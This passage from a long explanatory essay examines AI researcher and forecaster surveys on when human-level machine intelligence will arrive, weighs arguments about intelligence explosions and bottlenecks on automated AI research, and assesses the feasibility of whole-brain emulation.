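Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points to get a probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The 50% figure is an average of the researchers' individual estimates, so it doesn't mean that half of them expect HLMI by 2047 or that a typical researcher gives it a 50% chance. If half of them gave a 90% chance and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50% although nobody gave that answer. People who expect a very long wait also strongly affect the average. If three in ten respondents gave practically no chance by a certain year, the rest would have to average 71% for the overall average to reach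 50%.

A median behaves differently. Suppose five people give chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95% for the same year. The mean is 42%, but the median is 20%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, whereas the averaged curves for that round give 120. (The median may cover only the people who had to supply years, in which case the method of combining the answers explains only part of the difference.)

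Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. He proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers as two attempts to measure the same thing. On his analysis, the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

The HLMI answers alone gave the usual headline figure, a 50% chance by 2047, while Adamczewski's figure for almost the same year is 20%. Pooling can explain only part of this gap. FAOL had already reached 10% by 2037, so an equal average of the two curves would be at least 30% in 2047. His other choices, probably including the use of the median expert, must have lowered the figure further.

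Pooling makes sense if the gap is only a framing effect, since there is then no reason to publicise one set of answers and ignore the other. It is less helpful if many of the FAOL group were thinking about adoption, because the pooled date would describe neither event. Adamczewski's use of a range is an improvement either way, because a 55-year span between 20% and 80% shows how unsure researchers are much better than a single year does.

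*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that quotes his analysis, makes a fair complaint about reports that mention only HLMI. Readers who had heard only the FAOL date could just as fairly complain that the timelines were shorter than they had been told.

### Who answered

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample.

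These companies' staff may know things about coming models that others don't, though they also have more reason to be enthusiastic. A different mix of countries among respondents could also change the date. In 2023, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

The sample also changed in 2023, when AI Impacts drew it from six publication venues instead of two. In *FAQ*, a reply to criticism of the method, Grace names this as one of the biggest differences between the rounds. It doesn't seem to have caused the fall from 2060 to 2047, because researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones.

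Grace and colleagues acknowledge that being an expert in AI does not make someone a skilled forecaster. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their dates for 32 specific tasks by only one year on average, but they brought HLMI forward by 13 years and FAOL by 48, cutting the expected wait for each by about a third. Some of that change may be a reasonable response to a year that included the launch of GPT-4, but a 48-year shift suggests that researchers did not know when FAOL would arrive.

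The latest answers are also old. They date from December 2024, when nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-5, let alone the models that later made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3.

### What researchers expected after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked researchers what would happen after HLMI arrived. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 50% in 2016.

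They were more confident about the effect on technology. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30. Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, half of respondents said the argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave it about an even chance.

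Unlike Kurzweil, the typical respondent therefore didn't expect machines to go straight from HLMI to something far beyond it, though they didn't dismiss the possibility. A forecast of HLMI for 2047 doesn't imply superintelligence by that year.

These answers also make it less likely that the gap between HLMI and FAOL reflects a considered view that jobs are much harder than tasks. If researchers believed that machines would master every occupation some 70 years after mastering every task, they should have thought it unlikely that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions only 30 years after HLMI. The median answer was a 60% chance.

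### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts. It also surveys *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. A panellist who was certain that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes and lose would therefore also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

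The panel's forecast of AGI also depends on panellists' future judgements. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported answers from April and May of that year. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

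The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition a newspaper could easily drop by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". An expert who held both median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and that chance would reach 50% some years later.

The definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but harder because the machine has to be better than about nine in ten members of each profession. The panel must also agree that this has happened, which could take a while. These differences might explain why the panel's date is later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts' latest round, although the panel answered more than a year after that round. The choice of experts might also explain it. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

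### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anybody can enter forecasts and revise them as often as they like. In late July 2026, two of its questions about AGI had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters each. The combined forecasts were 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI.

These dates are much earlier than the others, but the standards are also quite different. As Metaculus first wrote it, the question about weakly general AI requires one unified system that can:

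- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to
- match the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

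The question about general AI sets a harder test. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, scoring at least 75% in each and 90% on average. A high score in one subject can therefore offset a lower score in another, but only if the lower score is at least 75%.

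Unlike HLMI, both questions use the single-system reading, but neither requires the system to do a person's job. A machine could assemble the car and pass all the exams without being able to replace a surgeon, or even a good secretary.

Some conditions could also delay the date for reasons that have little to do with ability. Most language models have probably been trained on far more than ten SAT exams, so a developer would have to remove exams from the training data. Somebody also has to run all the tests on one system and announce the result. A forecaster who expects companies not to take these steps should give a late date, however capable the models are.

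Grace and colleagues note that Metaculus's median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Those dates probably come from Metaculus's question about general AI. If so, by the summer of 2026 its forecasters had stopped moving the date earlier.

### Quoting a date with its definition

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI loosely, requiring it to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, but not every task or every occupation. The sample is small, but the result shows why it should not be compared with a forecast date for HLMI.

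| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, if science continues undisrupted | 1,580 AI researchers took part in the round, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| FAOL | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | The same round, but different respondents | 50% by 2098 |
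| Adamczewski's pooled figure | Machines can do all tasks or occupations | AI researchers, October 2023 | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts and superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
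| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests, including school mathematics and an Atari game | About 1,800 users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 users, July 2026 | October 2032 |

Forecasts for a single kind of work, such as the forecasting group AI Futures' dates for an automated coder, would need separate rows.

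Metaculus's users and AI researchers were forecasting different events, so the 66-year gap between their dates in the table does not mean that Metaculus's users are that much more optimistic. The HLMI and FAOL forecasts show that even a group of similar people can give dates decades apart when the wording changes.

News reports often leave out the definition. The headline of ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* promises the year AI will take control. The article gives 2047, the HLMI date from 2023, but then explains that this date doesn't mean AI will take control of the world. An accurate report of the latest round would say that in December 2024, AI researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

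## What each meaning implies about superintelligence

A predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is not a predicted date for superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence reason in three ways. Some start from the tasks at which machines already outperform humans, and others from a future in which machines outperform humans at everything. A third group thinks that outperforming humans at AI research alone would be enough to lead to superintelligence.

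### From some tasks to superintelligence

Deep Blue's win was no evidence that machines could do anything besides play chess. Likewise, a longer list of victories is no evidence that machines can do tasks that aren't on it. Machines that beat people at 900 of 1,000 tasks may make no progress on the other 100, which may include most of what people mean by intelligence.

The inference therefore needs a further premise. One candidate is that abilities correlate, so that a machine that excels at some tasks will soon excel at the rest. Abilities do roughly correlate in people, but Chalmers (2010) warns in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the idea of an intelligence explosion, that they may not in artificial systems. GPT-5's uneven abilities are an example.

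The method behind a machine's victory at one task might also work for others. AlphaZero's method worked for Go, chess and shogi, which all have fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody could have used it to write an essay. The methods behind language models work for far more tasks, so a language model's success at one task is better evidence about other tasks than Deep Blue's success at chess was. That evidence isn't conclusive, and it gets weaker as the other tasks become less like the ones machines have mastered.

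### From every task to superintelligence

Suppose HLMI has arrived, and for every task there is some machine that does it better and more cheaply than people. To meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the machines must also greatly exceed people and form one intellect.

The second requirement matters less than it seems to, because "every task" includes large tasks made up of smaller ones. Examples are running a hospital, assigning each part of a job to the right program, and building a new program for work that nobody has done before. If machines beat people at every task, some machine beats them at each of these too, and the machines together can do nearly everything that one general machine could. On the many-machines reading, then, machines together exceed humans in every domain almost by definition, but whether they exceed humans greatly would still have to be shown.

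The engineer Eric Drexler developed a similar picture in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described advanced AI as a range of services, each built for a limited kind of work. Together they could provide what people expect from a superintelligence, without any single general agent. One of the services would be developing new ones, so the range could keep growing. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the possibility that such a system could emerge unplanned from a market in AI tools.

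Bostrom might still refuse to call a collection of services a superintelligence, as he refused to count the scientific community as one. The distinction hardly matters to people whose jobs the services could do, but it matters more to people who worry that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals, since a collection of services need not have any.

Machines that did everything 1% better than the best human would meet the definition of HLMI but fall far short of Bostrom's, which requires them to be "greatly" better. But programs, unlike people, can be copied along with everything they have learned, and can run faster on better computers. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. This is plausible for work that many workers can share. However, human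 organisations also gain from having members with different specialities, and the researchers say it is an open question whether many copies of one model would gain similarly.

Machines that surpass humans at every task would be close to superintelligence, but they wouldn't necessarily have reached it. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey also didn't assume that one would automatically lead to the other.

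### Good's argument

The idea that superiority at AI research alone could lead to superintelligence comes from Good. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

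Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Chalmers fills in the reasoning between steps 3 and 4. A machine that is better than people at design can design a better machine than any that people can design. If people designed that machine, it is no better than the best they can design, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it builds.

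Good's argument works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. He compares his machine with one person at a time, but large teams build today's AI models. A machine could be a better engineer than any individual and still not outdo the company that made it. The argument requires a machine that surpasses the whole company at design, which is a much higher standard, though a company with a machine better than any individual engineer could run thousands of copies of it.

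Step 1 is also stronger than the argument requires. Steps 2 to 4 depend only on how well the machine designs machines, not on its ability at poetry or philosophy. Good had already put the idea in a weaker form in 1959, when he said that a machine that was "good enough" could be put to work on designing a better one (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises, each about a different level of machine:

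1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. (He calls this AI+.)
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (He calls this AI++, or superintelligence.)

Chalmers's premises imply that there will be superintelligence. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. Every premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. A lasting government ban on advanced AI would not show that Chalmers was wrong, because his conclusion is about what would happen if nothing stopped capable systems from using their abilities.

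One of his reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution was extremely lucky, or needed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods are easier to extend than others. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius just by getting better at it. By contrast, a developer who reaches human level through machine learning can probably improve the learning method or train the system for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

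The third premise is Good's explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The premise needs this thesis because a series of machines could each design a better one and still never reach superintelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each generation, no generation will ever be more than about 21% above the starting point.

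These percentages also assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" is meaningful. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where steady percentage growth becomes a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, since its units are arbitrary. Chalmers therefore allows only scales that fit our ordinary judgements well enough for a very high score to mean intelligence far beyond ours. This is reasonable, but nobody can then settle whether there has been an intelligence explosion from the shape of a graph alone.

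Machines could also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. Physical limits would stop this eventually, but perhaps only after the machines had become far faster than people.

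### An explosion that starts with one ability

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that it is. He assumes that some ability, G, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can make systems with proportionately more. He also assumes that people can build systems with more of G than people have, and that some other ability we care about, H, increases when G increases enough. If these assumptions hold and nothing prevents the process, both abilities will explode.

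Chalmers's example of G is programming. A better programmer may be able to write a program that is a better programmer still, whereas a better chess player doesn't produce better chess players. Task-level superiority can therefore lead to superintelligence if the task helps a system create more capable successors. The system that starts this process could be bad at poetry and unable to fold a shirt. Chalmers adds that in principle the process could even start from a system well below human level overall, although he doubts that such a system would have the necessary design ability.

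Without H, the result might be an exceptional programmer that was no better than before at settling a strike or running a clinical trial. Chalmers replies that the programmer need not have the other abilities itself, as long as it can build systems that do. This is a good reply for abilities that somebody can measure, but it is less convincing for those that depend on judgement, because developers have no reliable check to train against. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and suggest that self-improvement might stall because of it. To prevent that, good feedback would have to become available as fast as the systems improved and work for abilities beyond our own.

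AI research is also a broader job than programming. It includes choosing the questions, planning the experiments and deciding whether the results mean anything, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at this part of the job. A machine that surpassed people at AI research as a whole would have a fairly wide range of abilities, although not nearly as wide as HLMI requires.

### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

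In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines can approach human levels of it. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person.

Few things grow that fast for long. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the increase would take 20 years. Bostrom has used a model in which it takes 17.9 months and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models with a well-known projection from 1960, which extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026.

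Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one, because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem.

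He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. One slow component can hold up a whole process. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

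The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Elo ratings measure players' strength in both games, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This is Chalmers's problem about scales again, and here it counts against Thorstad's argument. It doesn't affect the transistor example in the same way, because it is hard to find any scale on which a 33-million-fold gain in intelligence makes sense.

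Thorstad is more persuasive about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different.

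Chalmers can avoid this last point by talking only about design ability, but then he needs evidence that better designers build proportionately better designers. Turing's machines don't provide that evidence, because it isn't clear that they could design anything.

Thorstad shows that nobody has established that machine intelligence will grow rapidly and keep doing so. He doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, or even unlikely over a longer period. Machines could meet Bostrom's definition without becoming a thousand times as intelligent and without an intelligence explosion.

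### Can machines keep up with harder research?

Genewein and colleagues reply to the point about ideas. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with artificial researchers could run more of them. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

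The researchers concede that this is a little optimistic, since part of the growth comes from spending more money. They separately estimate growth of 1.5 times a year from chips and 3 times from programs, or 4.5 times together. At that rate, the 18-fold increase would take just under two years, which is still very fast compared with the chip industry, which needed the same increase over four decades.

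A simple model shows why harder research need not mean slower progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the workforce doubles while the work grows by only half, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first took a year, all later doublings would fit into the next three years unless something else stopped them. But if each doubling took three times as much work as the one before, each would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow down.

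Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. It grew slowly by this standard in the chip industry, where the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while the effort required rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more work than the previous one. However, chips did not design their own successors, and software may be quite different.

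The model also assumes that AI systems can do all of the research and need nothing else. Real AI research requires experiments, which take time and use computers that the AI systems also need. Better software can make those computers more productive but can't increase their number.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 for programming and 50 for experiments. If programming becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 50 days, so research goes only twice as fast.

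In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 1 − *p* of its original time. The overall speed-up is therefore at most

1 / (1 − p)

Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the processes become faster. The whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however fast those processes get. If the automated share, *p*, becomes *s* times faster instead of instantaneous, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). The last column of the table shows this speed-up for *s* = 10.

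| Share of the work automated | Limit if that share takes no time | Speed-up if that share is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

The share has to be measured by time, not by the number of tasks. A machine might do 90 of a researcher's 100 daily tasks, but if those took only a quarter of the day, the limit would be 1.3 instead of 10.

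The formula also assumes that automated work can't replace any of the work that isn't automated. In the 100-day project, suppose the team ran ten experiments of five days each. If almost unlimited programming let them build simulations that made five of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 25 days and the speed-up would be four, twice the limit the formula gives. Such substitution might be easy in mathematics and very hard in a field where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. AI research probably falls in between, because its experiments mostly run on computers but can still take weeks. Automation can also add to the remaining work. If machines produce ten times as many results and people have to check them all, the limit will be lower than the formula gives.

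Even with no substitution, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. The calculation is therefore a better objection to growth without limit than to very fast progress. The limit also disappears when *p* reaches 100%, so, as in the 20-step job, the last few per cent of the work may matter more than all the rest.

### How much AI research machines do now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models "lead". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led. The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

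The bottleneck formula suggests these findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on exactly as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because Claude doesn't work instantly and presumably helps with some of the work that people lead. But it shows machines could take over a good deal of AI research before the pace doubled.

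For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen described a similar progression in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally carries out whole projects. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at AI research. The bottleneck calculation gives a reason to doubt this, unless coding takes up nearly all of a researcher's time.

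Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in companies.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. The sample also isn't representative. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and others by asking for recommendations. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and people who find the subject silly probably didn't reply.

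Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a public model would help competitors and that serving customers would use up computing power the company needed for its own research. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders won't be able to test the models that matter most and will have to rely on the companies' own published figures.

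### Other ways to reach superintelligence

Self-improvement is only one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe:

- **More scale:** developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. It is uncertain how much ability each increase will buy.
- **New methods:** researchers replace or greatly change the current way of building AI. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to forecast.
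- **Groups of agents:** many AGI systems work together, as people do in a company, and achieve what none of them could alone. This is where Drexler's services fit.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress might explode, or it might fade quickly.

The pathways can operate at the same time and reinforce one another. Only the fourth is Good's intelligence explosion, so even a complete refutation of it would leave the other three.

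All four could also run into obstacles. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that systems trained on human writing can recombine our concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If systems do have this limit, a single one might stay near human level at forming new concepts while being far faster and better informed. Genewein and colleagues also list a deliberate slowdown, for example after an accident, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters. In 2010 he thought a lack of motivation or active prevention was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion.

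### Does it matter whether a system is "general"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, say their argument doesn't depend on the term "general intelligence". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they tell readers they can call ChatGPT one if they like. They point out that there was no exact day when computers began to play chess at human level, but they had passed that level by the time a program could crush the world champion. Their concern is that future systems will do more things better.

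They are right that a label doesn't change what a system can do. A program that could break into any computer would be dangerous even if everyone agreed it was narrow. People may also keep arguing about whether a system counts as AGI long after it has become powerful enough to worry about.

But their conclusion still depends on general superiority, even if they don't use the word "general". They define superhuman AI as AI that outperforms the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks, with a few exceptions allowed. They define superintelligence as AI so far ahead that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. To predict that machines will reach either level, they need evidence about many tasks, or an argument like Good's that leads from a few tasks to the rest.

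## What sceptics about mind uploading deny

Mind uploading succeeds only if four things hold:

- *Practicability*: engineers can scan a brain and model it in enough detail.
- *Computability*: a computer can reproduce what the brain does.
- *Consciousness*: the resulting emulation has experiences.
- *Identity*: the emulation is the person whose brain it was, and not just a copy.

A sceptic needs to deny only one of these four conditions. Someone can also be fairly optimistic about all four and still expect uploading to fail. If they think each condition is 80% likely, given the ones before it, they should put the chance of success at 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

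*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a workshop of experts in Oxford, makes similar distinctions. Its lowest criterion for success is a list of the brain's parts. A higher one is an emulation that keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and the two highest are an emulation that is conscious and one that continues the original person's life. Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to say how anyone could meet the last two.

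### Scanning and modelling a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a chatbot trained on somebody's diary a simulation rather than an emulation, even if it fools their friends, because it only matches the person's output. An emulation has to produce that output through the same internal causes. If someone asked about a childhood memory not mentioned in the diary, the chatbot would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

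Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom describe 11 levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table shows five of them, with the computing power each would need to run a human brain in real time and two estimates of the year when a million dollars would buy that much power. The earlier estimate assumes that computers improve as fast as supercomputers had been improving, and the later one assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

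| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also the electrical currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
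| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Most of the workshop's experts thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. That range is wide, because level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4. The earlier dates were too optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer generally recognised as reaching 10¹⁸ operations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

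The roadmap depends on the assumption that at some level the finer details stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. A programmer can predict what a program will do without following the electrons in the chip, because the chip's logic doesn't depend on their exact paths. Turbulent water has no such level, so a small disturbance can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulent water in this respect.

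Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued in the *New York Times* in 2015 that we are very far from capturing the necessary detail, though he saw no reason in principle why uploading couldn't happen one day. He argued that a map of the connections between neurons would not be enough, because each synapse is a complicated molecular machine whose state affects how it passes on signals and how it changes with use. He doubted that any existing method could preserve all this in a dead brain, and suggested that the technology to recreate a mind might be thousands or even millions of years away.

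One reply is that brains work despite being full of random noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out. An emulation whose errors were smaller than this noise would behave as the original brain might have. This is a good reason to think that engineers don't have to copy every molecule, but they would still have to work out which molecules they can ignore.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, thinks that people trying to upload a mind can't ignore much of the brain's chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons work, and can switch a whole circuit on or off without altering its wiring. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such substances act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections. An upload made from the wiring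 alone might therefore lack the original's temperament. Mandelbaum asks whether an upload that was a "sickly sloth" would still be you if you were full of energy.

This is a strong argument against relying on a wiring diagram, but Sandberg and Bostrom didn't propose that. Level 6 of their scheme includes neurotransmitters. Mandelbaum's argument implies that emulation would take more resources and arrive later, as he says himself. It would rule emulation out in practice only if the necessary detail went down to single molecules.

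The worm is the best evidence that wiring isn't enough. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a PhD student who works on brain emulation, says scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity. Computer models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour, but that is a much lower standard than emulating its brain activity.

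Research on larger brains is further behind. Researchers have mapped the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and models based on the map correctly predict how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming. The largest volume of mouse brain they have reconstructed in this detail is one cubic millimetre. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly 0.00007% of a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample.

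This checking is slow because the software that traces neurons through the images makes mistakes. Checking the fly brain took 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking it another $7–21 billion. The checking alone would cost between $100 and $300 per neuron.

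Better software is bringing the cost down quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human brain would cost about $86 billion, a huge project but one that a large government could conceivably fund.

The hardest problem is finding out how each neuron behaves, and a cheaper map wouldn't solve it. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record activity in a living one, and light scatters before it gets very deep into brain tissue. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. In the worm, researchers have managed about half. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone who emulates a mammal will have to infer what its neurons do from what they look like, using rules learned from small animals. Nobody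 yet knows how to do this reliably. Even a model that matches recorded activity may be wrong, because quite different settings can produce the same activity.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power or of money for scanning was most likely to delay emulation. By 2025 the main obstacle was a shortage of good experimental data. This change favours the sceptics, because engineers had a fairly good record of making computers faster, but there is no comparable trend to extrapolate in working out what a neuron does from its appearance.

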